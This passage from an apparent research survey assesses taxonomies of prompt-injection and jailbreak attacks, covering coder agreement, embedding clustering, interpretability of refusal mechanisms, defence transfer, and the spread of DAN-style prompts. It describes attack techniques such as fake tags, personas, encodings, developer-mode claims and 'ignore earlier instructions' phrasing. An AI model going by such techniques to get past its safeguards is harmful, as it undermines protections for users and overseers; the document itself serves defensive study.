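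The study needs two samples. Attacks drawn at random from recent benchmarks or incidents would show how much coders agree in ordinary use, and a separate set of difficult cases would test the boundaries between categories. For PIAtlas, a difficult case could be a line formatted like a heading that says the message comes from the security team. Coders could call it structural spoofing because of the format or social engineering because of the claim. For the Iyer grid, the email attack is a good choice because it fits two rows. Researchers should report agreement separately for each sample, because they could raise or lower a combined figure just by changing the proportion of difficult cases.

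Each category also needs its own agreement figure, based on enough attacks to give a reasonably precise estimate. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, the experts agreed on the cell for nine of the 15 attacks (60%) from the information disclosure branch of the tree. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%, so agreement in this category could be poor or quite good. A random sample of 300 attacks would have the same problem, because it would include only about 15 from a category that makes up 5% of attacks. Researchers can include more attacks from rare categories, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the overall figure.

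Researchers should also publish a table showing which categories coders confused with each other. Two categories that coders often mix up may need a clearer boundary or may belong together, while disagreements scattered across the whole scheme suggest that coders are rushed or poorly trained. Readers can also use the table to calculate whichever measure of agreement they prefer.

The main agreement figures should come from the labels that coders gave before any discussion, as they did in the study by Iyer and colleagues. Discussion afterwards is useful for finding out why coders disagreed. Some coders should also label part of the sample again a few weeks later, to check whether they assign the same categories. If the designers then change a definition, they need to test it on new attacks, since the coders will remember what they decided about the old ones.

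## Do the categories match patterns in attack text and inside models?

Coders may agree on a label only because they are following the same definitions. Some researchers have therefore used an algorithm to group the attacks, or recorded how the attacks change a model's internal states, and only then compared the results with the categories.

### Clustering the PIAtlas templates

Damianakis and Psounis expected attacks built in the same way to form dense regions with gaps between them. They measured how similar two texts are by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model called an encoder produces from each text. They embedded 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks, replacing each attacker's request with a placeholder because PIAtlas classifies how an attack is built, not what the attacker requests.

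Encoders usually place texts by meaning, so two attacks on bank accounts could end up close together even if one uses a fake tag and the other a persona. Damianakis and Psounis therefore ran their main encoder, F2LLM, with and without the instruction "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." They also tried another encoder, Qwen3-Embedding, without an instruction.

They grouped the embeddings with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm did not use the technique labels to form the groups, but they chose 33 clusters because 33 PIAtlas techniques occur in these templates.

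To score the clusters, they compared them with the set of classes and techniques in each template, of which there are 631. Mutual information measures how much easier it is to guess a template's label set once one knows its cluster. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects this for chance, much as kappa does for agreement:

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the clusters and the label sets, and *E* is its average value for random groupings of the same sizes. *M* is the average uncertainty in the two groupings, and *I* would equal *M* if they matched exactly. An AMI of 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. The correction for chance matters when there are many small label sets. If every template had its own cluster, the cluster would always identify the label set, but any random assignment would do the same, so AMI would be 0. A score of 1 was impossible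 here because 33 clusters cannot match 631 label sets exactly.

F2LLM's clusters had an AMI of 0.363 without the instruction and 0.514 with it. Sorting the templates by source benchmark gives 0.40, because each benchmark reuses a few techniques, so the clusters scored above this baseline only with the instruction.

K-means results vary with the random starting points, so the table gives averages over five runs. The last column leaves out the 2,000 templates from the agent benchmark ASB, which combine just five wrappers with 400 tool names.

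| Grouping | AMI, all templates | AMI without ASB |
|---|---|---|
| F2LLM with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Source benchmark | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| F2LLM without the instruction | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The instruction still helps when ASB is left out, but its advantage falls from 0.17 to 0.04. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling five wrappers apart.

Damianakis and Psounis attribute the moderate scores to the encoders, not the labels, because two runs of their labelling model agreed closely. However, the labelling model and the author who checked it gave identical sets of techniques to only 56% of the records checked. The share may be higher for benchmark templates, because the sample included competition attacks and extra cases from the rarer classes. Still, wrong labels probably lowered the scores somewhat.

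### Same techniques, different benchmarks

Damianakis and Psounis also counted how often two templates share a cluster, both among the 33 clusters and among ten clusters on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. The table gives the percentage of pairs of templates that share a cluster, for F2LLM with the instruction.

| Pair of templates | Map, 10 clusters | Full embeddings, 33 clusters |
|---|---|---|
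| Same techniques, same benchmark | 97.8% | 47.8% |
| Different techniques, same benchmark | 39.3% | 9.3% |
| Same techniques, different benchmarks | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Different techniques, different benchmarks | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Pairs of templates that use identical techniques but come from different benchmarks share a cluster only 0.3% of the time. Damianakis and Psounis compare this with about 15% for random pairs, but many random pairs come from the same benchmark. A fairer comparison is with pairs that differ in both techniques and benchmark, which share a cluster 1.3% of the time. Across benchmarks, then, templates that used the same techniques were no more likely to share a cluster.

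This is strong evidence that the label sets are not natural regions of attack text, at least as these encoders represent it. If they were, attacks that two people independently built in the same way should be close together. The high figure within benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four hundred ASB templates share each wrapper and differ only in the name of a tool, so an algorithm can group them by their common wording. Such clusters seem to reflect where the texts came from more than how the attacks work.

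Damianakis and Psounis explain that each benchmark has its own style, and that encoders trained to represent meaning also respond to topic, vocabulary and grammar. They leave building an encoder that ignores these differences to future work. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure to find the expected regions. One way to test it is to ask several people to write attacks with each of several techniques, so that author and technique vary independently. Another is to have one model rewrite every template in a common style before clustering. If templates with the same techniques still did not cluster together, the explanation would look much weaker.

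The pair counts give most weight to the largest benchmarks, so a few differences in house style could account for much of the 0.3%. At least one cluster on the map is also an exception. Its 182 templates include most of AgentDojo's, which the email attack resembles, and some from another benchmark, PIArena. Social engineering occurs in 99% of these templates and structural spoofing in only 36%, so they mainly share the persuasion rather than the fake tag.

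The map is weaker evidence than the full embeddings because Damianakis and Psounis tried four ways of reducing them to two dimensions and kept the one that best preserved agreement with their labels.

HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and can leave scattered points out, provides a more direct test of the expected gaps. On the embeddings made with the instruction, it found only two clusters, with an AMI of 0.093. Without the instruction, it found four and set aside 70% of the templates as noise. Damianakis and Psounis do not treat these scores as comparable with those from k-means, which must assign every template to a cluster. Density is also hard to estimate when each text is represented by 5,120 numbers, but the results give no sign of the many separate regions that Damianakis and Psounis expected.

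### Attack types inside the model

An encoder's embedding shows how attack texts resemble one another, but the target model may respond to quite different features. A model computes a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for each token at each layer. Researchers often look for a direction in these numbers, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases that goes with some property, such as whether a request is harmful. They can also add or remove the pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

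Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that activations cluster by type of jailbreak. The clusters alone reveal little about how jailbreaks work, since encoded text and a persona would produce different activations even if both worked in the same way. The researchers then extracted a vector from one type of jailbreak and used it to change the model's activations during attacks of other types, which made those attacks less effective. Random vectors served as a control. They suggested that different jailbreaks may work through similar internal mechanisms, possibly by weakening the model's representation of the prompt as harmful, but they were cautious about claiming causation.

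Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting dataset of 10,800 attempts on five open models. For each model they trained probes, which are small classifiers that use the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed. Some probes were linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and others could detect more complicated patterns.

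The probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two when tested on new attempts that used methods from the training data. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was between 41% and 64% for four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It was between 74% and 79% for the fifth, Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

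### Why a probe can fail on a new method

The failure to transfer may come from the probes. Success rates varied widely between methods. Against Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by learning how often each method works and recognising which one was used. This would not help with a method missing from the training data, even if all the methods exploit the same weakness.

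A probe's accuracy also depends on the cut-off score above which it predicts success. Suppose a new method succeeds in 30 of 300 attempts, and a probe scores all 30 successes higher than any of the failures. If the unfamiliar wording raises every score above the cut-off, the probe predicts 300 successes and is right only 10% of the time, even though it ranked the attempts perfectly.

The probes' low accuracy on attack methods left out of training may reflect a misplaced cut-off rather than a failure to find a shared pattern. The probes learned from data in which half the attempts had succeeded, but the tests on omitted methods apparently used all 300 attempts, whatever their success rate. Against Llama 3.2 3B, no method succeeded more than about 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The actual probes averaged between 55%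 and 64%. Measuring how well they ranked successful attempts above failed ones would show which explanation is right.

Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect. Their result is good evidence against a simple signal that works across all methods, but weaker evidence that each method has its own mechanism.

They also used the probes to alter the models' hidden states while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. Without this intervention, the models complied with 21% of the requests on average. Pushing the states in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with success raised compliance to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to about 5%. With linear probes, the figures were 28% and 15%. The features the probes found therefore affect compliance. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment does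 not show that any particular attack works through these features, or distinguish between types of attack.

### Common causes and common outputs

The vector that Ball and colleagues found might represent a cause that the attacks share, or only the compliance that all successful jailbreaks produce. An internal change that restores refusal could stop many types of attack without affecting what makes each one work. Similarly, paracetamol lowers a fever from either flu or malaria, though they are different diseases.

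The same ambiguity affects *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text. For each of five categories of harm, it derives a direction from 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals. Each direction greatly reduced the success of attacks in the other four categories. But comparing successes with refusals will naturally pick out the difference between complying and refusing. The categories also group attacks by harm, such as violence or financial harm, not by technique, so the result provides little evidence about whether different techniques share a cause.

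*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks resemble harmless requests in an early layer and plain harmful requests by layer 15. This could simply mean that the model represents the attacker's goal by that layer. *TERM* (2026) instead plots several families of attack separately, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Some families form fairly distinct clusters, while others overlap or lie close to harmless prompts, and no single region contains them all. These results are only suggestive, because the layout changed with the choice of harmless prompts and the plotting method, t-SNE, can distort large distances.

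Researchers can distinguish types of attack better if they measure more than one internal signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, identifies one direction for how harmful an instruction is and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it treats the instruction as harmful.

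*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three successful attacks, just before the model began to answer. It found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Attack | Approach | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewriting the request in ordinary language | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

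These differences fit the idea that personas and obfuscation work in different ways. They are also evidence against the idea that all jailbreaks work by weakening the harmfulness signal, because that signal remains in DAN. But with only one attack per approach, we can't tell whether a difference comes from the approach or from the particular attack. PAIR is also a search method, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, so its prompts may use several techniques. PAIR succeeds even with the refusal signal present, so that signal cannot be enough to make the model refuse.

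Once the model was writing its answer, the signals for DAN and PAIR resembled those for ordinary harmful answers, while CodeAttack's stayed weaker and separate. Findings can therefore depend on when researchers record activations. Activations from when the model reads the prompt may reveal different causes, while those from when it answers may mostly reflect the harmful text it is producing.

### What would justify calling a category a mechanism

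*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) comes closest to providing the kind of evidence a mechanism label needs. The researchers wrote four role-play wrappers and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. This let them measure how strongly four models distinguished harmful from harmless requests, both at the request itself and at the tokens that introduce the answer.

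When role-play overcame a refusal, the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests kept about 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, in the later layers of three models. At the start of the answer, it kept only 9% to 14%, compared with 26% to 30% when the model still refused. The models apparently still represented the request as harmful, but this had less influence on the answer.

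So far this is only a correlation. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) argues that most such analyses describe overall shifts in active representations without identifying which safety features should have responded and what suppressed them. Chowdhury and colleagues went further by changing the prompt one part at a time and then editing the model. They divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and a closing section of tasks and rules, and tested all eight combinations. Adding the scenario to the closing section raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average, and adding the persona to both raised it by another 12. The scenario and the closing section each had more effect when the other was present, so a technique's effect may depend on what the attacker combines it with.

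In Llama 3.1 8B, they traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. When they left the scenario in the prompt but replaced these heads' outputs with those recorded without it, harmful compliance fell by 56 points on requests reserved for the test. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Inserting the scenario's head outputs into a prompt without a scenario raised compliance by only about 20 points, so the heads are important to the scenario's effect but do not produce all of it. The closing rules depended more on a different component in an earlier layer.

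These results give some support to treating scenarios and response rules as separate techniques, at least in this model. Chowdhury and colleagues do not claim to have found a complete or unique circuit. When they adjusted the models' states more broadly to undo the effect of a scenario, the refusal rate on the harmless requests rose by 33 percentage points for Llama and 87 for Gemma, so part of that adjustment was evidently a general push towards refusal.

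They also studied only role-play, but putting attacks in a category implies that they differ from other attacks. To test that, researchers would need to find an edit to the model's internals that stops attacks in one category, then try it on attacks in others. The table shows three invented results for an edit derived from some persona attacks.

| Other persona attacks stopped | Encoding attacks stopped | Harmless requests refused | Likely explanation |
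|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 60% | The edit mostly makes the model refuse |
| 80% | 75% | 3% | Both categories depend on something the edit repairs |
| 80% | 10% | 3% | Persona attacks have a mechanism of their own |

The last result would justify calling the persona category a mechanism in that model, especially if adding the corresponding internal change made the model comply with a plain request. The persona attacks in the test should come from different authors. Otherwise the edit might work only on one person's wording, just as the PIAtlas clusters followed the style of each benchmark. The researchers would then need to repeat the test on other models, since the same persona may work differently in each.

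These internal studies all concern jailbreaks, mostly in small open models, so they leave the PIAtlas classes for prompt injection largely untested. Researchers could use the email attack to test whether its fake tag and its claim to be the user belong in different classes. They could make one version with only the tag and another with only the claim, then use role classifiers like those of Ye and colleagues to edit the model's states so that it treats the hidden instruction as document text. If the edit stopped both versions and the assistant still followed the user's real instructions, the two classes would probably share a mechanism. If it stopped only the version with the tag, that would be a good reason to keep the classes separate.

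## Do the categories predict which attacks and defences will work?

An attack label can help a defender even if nobody knows how the attacks work. If a filter that stops one "fake tag" attack reliably stops others with that label, the defender can use the label to plan defences. Few researchers have tested attack categories in this way. Most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for another purpose, such as comparing defences.

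### What a fair test looks like

Suppose a team has measured how often a defence stops each of many attacks. To test a set of categories, the team hides all the results for one category and predicts them from the results for the others. If the prediction is accurate, the defence treats the hidden category like the rest, and the label doesn't help predict the results. If the prediction is poor, the team reveals the result for one attack in the category and uses it to predict the results for the rest of that category. A small error in this second prediction means that attacks in the category behave alike. The team repeats the test for every category and every choice of revealed attack, then averages the errors.

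The team also needs something to compare the error with, because almost any grouping looks good if the defence stops nearly everything. It can therefore repeat the test with two rival groupings. One sorts the attacks at random into groups of the same sizes. The other sorts them by the similarity of their text, which a computer can do without a taxonomy. The measure is the improvement in prediction error:

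G = (E_rival − E_labels) / E_rival

Here E is the average error after the team reveals one result. G is 100% for perfect labels, 0% for labels that are as good as the rival, and negative for worse ones.

In an invented example, a defence is tested on nine attacks and stops between 10% and 90% of attempts, depending on the attack. Predicting the results in each category from those in the other two gives an average error of about 32 percentage points. The table shows the error after the team reveals one result per group.

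| Grouping | Attempts stopped in each group (%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 90, 80, 70 / 60, 50, 40 / 30, 20, 10 | 13.3 |
| Text similarity | 90, 80, 60 / 70, 50, 40 / 30, 20, 10 | 17.8 |
| Random groups | Average over all possible groups | 33.3 |

G is 60% against random groups but only 25% against text similarity. A paper that reported only the 60% would overstate the taxonomy's value, because a computer could have achieved most of the improvement by comparing texts.

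The team must also make sure that it is testing the categories and not something correlated with them. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, notes that the published examples of one attack family all carry the same underlying request, so a detector might seem to recognise the technique when it had only learned the request. The researchers therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without it.

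The source of the prompts can mislead in the same way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts by leaving out one dataset at a time. Eleven of its 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so in an ordinary test a classifier could do well only by recognising a dataset's style. The result also depends on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automatic judges and points out that one may reject a response that another counts as a successful jailbreak.

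### Defences that meet an unfamiliar family

Several studies have carried out the first half of the test, which is to try a defence on a category of attack that wasn't used to develop it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector on three families of attack that extract an application's system prompt, then tested it on a fourth. Averaged over the four ways of choosing which family to leave out, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms. The boundaries between these families evidently didn't affect how well the detector worked. However, all four families share a goal, so the detector may have learned to recognise that goal whatever the technique.

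The defence in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* worked almost as well when transferred between categories of harm, with average attack success rates within 1.8 percentage points of those under the original defence. Knowing the category of harm would therefore have been little help in predicting how well this defence worked. By contrast, the probes Kirch and colleagues trained to predict successful jailbreaks often did badly on attack methods that were not in their training data.

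*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guardrails, which are models that screen prompts, detected 54% to 91% of attacks from public benchmarks but only 3% to 50% in categories of prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. The study doesn't show that the change of category caused the drop, because the prompts were also new. Developers may have trained the guardrails on the public prompts, and the guardrails might have missed new prompts of the old types too. Some of the new categories contained only about ten prompts, so a single prompt could change a category's detection rate by about ten percentage points.

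### Learning from one example

The second half of the test is whether one attack predicts the rest of its category. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Rapid Response*, which examines whether a developer who sees a new jailbreak can quickly block others like it. They chose six strategies, including hiding a request in a cipher, escalating over several messages, and filling the prompt with examples of a model complying. For each strategy, they gave a defence as few as one successful attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it for the defence to learn from.

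The best defence used these imitations to retrain a guard model that screens inputs. With one example per strategy, it reduced successful attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over three target models. It also reduced successful attacks that used a new variant of each strategy by 93.6%. For example, the guard was trained on two encodings for the cipher strategy and tested on a third. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

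Another defence had a language model write search patterns that match the text of known attacks. It also did very well on attacks of the same kind, but it lost much more of its effect on the new variants than the retrained guard did. So in this experiment, the retrained guard learned something broader than the wording of the attacks.

This is good evidence that one example of a strategy can help against its variants, but it is weaker evidence for the categories themselves. Peng and colleagues always trained the guard on all six strategies together, so its success against one strategy may have come partly from examples of another. For example, the new variant of the escalation strategy encoded the user's messages, and the guard's training data already included encoded attacks among the cipher examples. To find out how much the category matters, the researchers could retrain the guard on one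 strategy at a time and test it on all six.

### Eight defences, attack by attack

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *JailbreakRadar* to try the one-example test on real results. They ran 17 jailbreak attacks against nine models with 160 forbidden questions, then measured how eight defences changed the success of 16 of the attacks. They sort attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt, which puts the 16 in five categories: prompts that people shared online, obfuscation, search by mutation, search guided by feedback, and generation by a specially trained model.

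Four of the automatic methods start from jailbreaks that people wrote. This suggests a rival classification that sorts the attacks roughly by lineage into only two groups. One contains those four methods and the three prompts shared online, and the other contains the remaining nine attacks.

The table applies the test to three of the defences. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that checks for jailbreaks, the perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe content. The test is to predict the percentage of an attack's successes that a defence removes, using the result for another attack in the same group. Each figure is the average error of these predictions, in percentage points.

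| Defence | Random groups | Five categories | Human-written ancestor or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 51 | 21 | 12 |
| Perplexity filter | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

The five categories predict Prompt Guard's performance much better than random groups do, with a G of about 59%, and lineage predicts it better still. Prompt Guard removed at least 98% of the successes of each of the seven attacks descended from human-written prompts, but no more than 15% for eight of the other nine. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts derived from a few originals are easy to detect because they resemble each other and look unlike ordinary messages. Lineage predicts performance here because the copies have kept the wording that Prompt Guard detects.

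For the other two defences, neither grouping does noticeably better than chance. The perplexity filter had a large effect on only two attacks, which belong to different categories. Labels that help with choosing one defence may therefore not help with choosing another.

These figures are only a rough guide, since each category contains two to four attacks. The lineage grouping also has an unfair advantage, because Chu and colleagues noticed the pattern in the same results. A fairer test would apply both groupings to attacks published since.

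Other evidence also suggests that the best defence depends on the type of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two automatic ways of finding jailbreaks: a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects prompts, and a search in which a language model proposes the prompts. The table shows how often each search got past two safeguards.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Search by a language model |
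|---|---|---|
| A guard model | 3% | About 19% |
| A prompt that encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |

The guard looks better than the prompt when tested with only the genetic search, but worse when tested with only the other search. The comparison between searches is not quite fair, because the genetic search typically tried 720 candidates for each harmful behaviour and the other search only 24. But trying more candidates should have helped the genetic search against both safeguards, and it did worse than the other search against the guard. The type of search therefore probably matters, but PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the attacker found the text.

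### PIAtlas's pairing of classes and defences

Damianakis and Psounis make the most explicit predictions about defences, because they pair every PIAtlas class with methods that should counter it.

| Class | Defences that should counter it |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Detecting when the model drifts from its task; training it to rank instructions |
| Structural spoofing | Marking off untrusted text from trusted text |
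| Obfuscation | Decoding text before inspecting it; filtering encoded or improbable text |
| Social engineering | Training against persuasion; verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | Training the model to behave the same in any scenario; limiting personas |
| Output coercion | Checking the output; restricting how a reply may begin; enforcing a fixed format |

The pairing implies that each defence should reduce attacks in its own class more than attacks in other classes. Damianakis and Psounis support this prediction by explaining which property of the model each class exploits, not by running a controlled test. They leave class-by-class tests of existing defences to future work.

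The results from Chu and colleagues allow a partial check of the defences recommended for obfuscation. The perplexity filter reduced successful attacks by 87% for requests translated into Zulu and by 84% for GCG, an algorithm that produces meaningless strings, but had no effect on requests encoded in Base64. PIAtlas would count all three as obfuscation. The table also recommends decoding, which should expose a Base64 request, so the results don't refute the pairing. But a defender can't choose between the two remedies from the class alone and needs the finer label (translation, meaningless string or encoding).

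PIAtlas's labels also don't show how many sets of defences a composite attack requires. The email attack belongs to three classes, so PIAtlas suggests three sets, but one may be enough. If the attack needs all three of the fake tag, the claim to be the user and the added step, a defence against any one of them will stop it. If each would work alone, the defender has to counter all three.

A direct test would need attacks that each belong to only one class, with several people writing the attacks in each class and all of them using the same set of requests. Researchers could run every attack against every defence and compare how much each defence reduced the success rate of each class. A defence that reduced all six rates equally might be a good one, but pairing it with a particular class would not have helped to predict its effect.

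Damianakis and Psounis also expect the classes to help people find attacks. In preliminary work, they used the taxonomy to guide a language model that repeatedly improved attacks from AgentDojo, and they report a high success rate. They have not yet compared this search with the same search without the taxonomy, which they acknowledge they must do to show any gain in speed.

### Giving a detector the taxonomy

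In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model detects jailbreaks better if its instructions include a taxonomy of them. They asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva, a small Italian and English model, and collected 1,364 conversations, of which 185 were successful attacks. They labelled the conversations with their own taxonomy of seven families of technique.

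The detection test used 91 successful jailbreaks. GPT-5 received the user's messages from each one and had to name the technique or answer that the conversation was harmless.

| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Detected with and without the taxonomy | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without it | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

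The reason for the improvement is less clear. All 91 conversations were attacks, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and a long list of tricks might make the detector flag more conversations whether or not they are attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues also didn't test a rival list, such as the same techniques shuffled into arbitrary families, or a plain description of what jailbreaks are. Without such a comparison, the result shows that extra information about jailbreaks helps, but not that these particular categories do.

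In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that made each attack succeed. On average, it found 26% of the correct labels at the level of families with the taxonomy and 22% without it. At the next level down, it found 20% with the taxonomy and 14% without it. The detector therefore noticed many more attacks than it could classify, so putting attacks in the right category may explain little of its better detection.

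In the students' conversations, success rates by family ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning, which here means adding false or gradually more harmful material to the conversation. Requests with no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. The differences between families are fairly small, and the tasks may explain part of them, since one task (getting round an arbitrary restriction) had a success rate of 48%. Most conversations also had several labels, so the families overlap.

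### Predicting from the model instead of the attack

All of these experiments try to learn from the attack, whereas Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, look for similarities between models. They put the same questions to 82 models from 24 providers and turned each answer into an embedding. Two models count as close if they give similar answers. They predict a new model's vulnerability from the known results for its neighbours.

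The method is most useful when a tester can ask only a few questions. With five questions, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for a tester who only counted the new model's failures on those questions. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score about 0.25. With 50 questions, a combination of both methods reached 0.94, but that combination gave most of the weight to the new model's own failures.

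Helm and colleagues used 12 categories of question, eleven for kinds of harm and one for harmless requests. Questions from any single category helped predict the success of attacks in all the others, and even the harmless questions did about as well as a typical harmful category. They concluded that the method captures a model's general behaviour more than its weakness to a particular category. The harm categories therefore seem to matter little for predicting vulnerability, but the study didn't test categories of technique. A model could be vulnerable to encodings but resistant to personas, and an overall success rate wouldn't show the difference.

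Chu and colleagues found that attacks translated into Zulu succeeded on 79% of questions with GPT-3.5 but only 1% with PaLM 2, while one persona prompt succeeded on 99% and 88% respectively. A technique label is therefore a poor guide to success unless one also knows the model. A fuller test could compare predictors that use technique labels, similarities between models, or both, to see whether adding the labels to the model similarities reduces the error.

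Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences transfer between similar models. The defence was an example of a refusal placed before the user's prompt, chosen because it worked best on a given model. Borrowing the example from the most similar model reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one from a model by the same provider. These figures come from checking the answers for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers instead, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so most of the advantage disappeared.

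The defence also reduced the models' compliance with harmless requests, from 73% to 41% under the examples chosen for them. Harmful answers fell by about the same amount on attacks not used to choose the example. The effect that transferred between models may therefore have been mostly a general tendency to refuse. As with edits to a model's internals, tests of whether categories predict a defence's performance should also measure refusals of harmless requests.

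### Whether predictions expire

Attackers respond to defences, so a prediction based on last year's attacks may fail this year. *Steering Beyond the Support* argues that defences that adjust a model's internal states are trained on a fixed set of jailbreaks and fail on unseen attacks as jailbreaks evolve. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. They also warn that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works might design attacks around it.

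The usual reply is that particular prompts stop working but broad classes of attack last. Chu and colleagues' results support the first claim, though not consistently. The persona prompt that worked on 99% of questions with Vicuna, an open model from 2023, worked on 13% with Llama 2 and none with Llama 3. Yet it worked on every question with DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the study. A prompt that stops working on one developer's models can evidently still work on another's.

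Broad classes last longer, but the predictions attached to them can still change. Base64 attacks succeeded on 14% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 49% with GPT-4, perhaps because a more capable model is better at reading encoded text. The class "obfuscation" covers both results, and it will also cover encodings nobody has invented yet, because its definition specifies little about what the encoding looks like or how a model will respond to it.

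The variants in Peng and colleagues' experiment are better evidence for the reply, because a guard that had seen one attack per strategy also stopped most of the new variants. But the researchers fixed those variants in advance. A real attacker could keep changing an attack until it passed the guard, or switch to another class. People in the LLMail-Inject competition may have switched classes when they used so much spoofing and obfuscation.

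Researchers could settle much of this by testing predictions on later attacks. They would fix the category definitions on a given date, measure how a defence performs on attacks published before then, and use the categories to predict its performance on attacks published three, six and twelve months later. They would compare these predictions with ones based on text similarity. If broad classes outlast particular prompts, the error in the category-based predictions should grow more slowly than the error in the similarity-based ones, and G should rise with time.

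## Descent, naming and test coverage among attacks in circulation

A test that uses old attacks to predict results on later ones is fair only if the later attacks are new. If many of them are copies with a few words changed, almost any classification will seem to predict well. Testers therefore need to know which attacks descend from which, and which names refer to the same attack. Several teams have looked for this information in attacks that people share, publish or plant on websites.

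### Families of jailbreak prompts

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the network into communities, which are groups with many links within each group and few links between groups.

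Shen and colleagues found 131 communities of similar jailbreak prompts, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared a small community's prompts on two sources over 42 days. For the larger communities, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and modify a jailbreak that works and soon drop one that doesn't.

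The oldest large community of prompts contains DAN, a persona that can "do anything now", and its close variants. DAN first appears in the data on 8 January 2023 in one Reddit forum, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. The community stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because developers had patched their models. Prompts in a later community combined more techniques, including claiming that a developer mode was on and telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. They averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the DAN community.

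These communities group prompts by resemblance, since nobody recorded who copied whom. "DAN" is among the ten most distinctive keywords of four of the eleven largest communities, and "betterdan" is among those of a fifth. The five may be one family that the 0.5 threshold split, or some authors may have borrowed a famous name for prompts they wrote themselves. Shared misspellings could help decide between these explanations, as in the earlier example of the encoded persona prompt.

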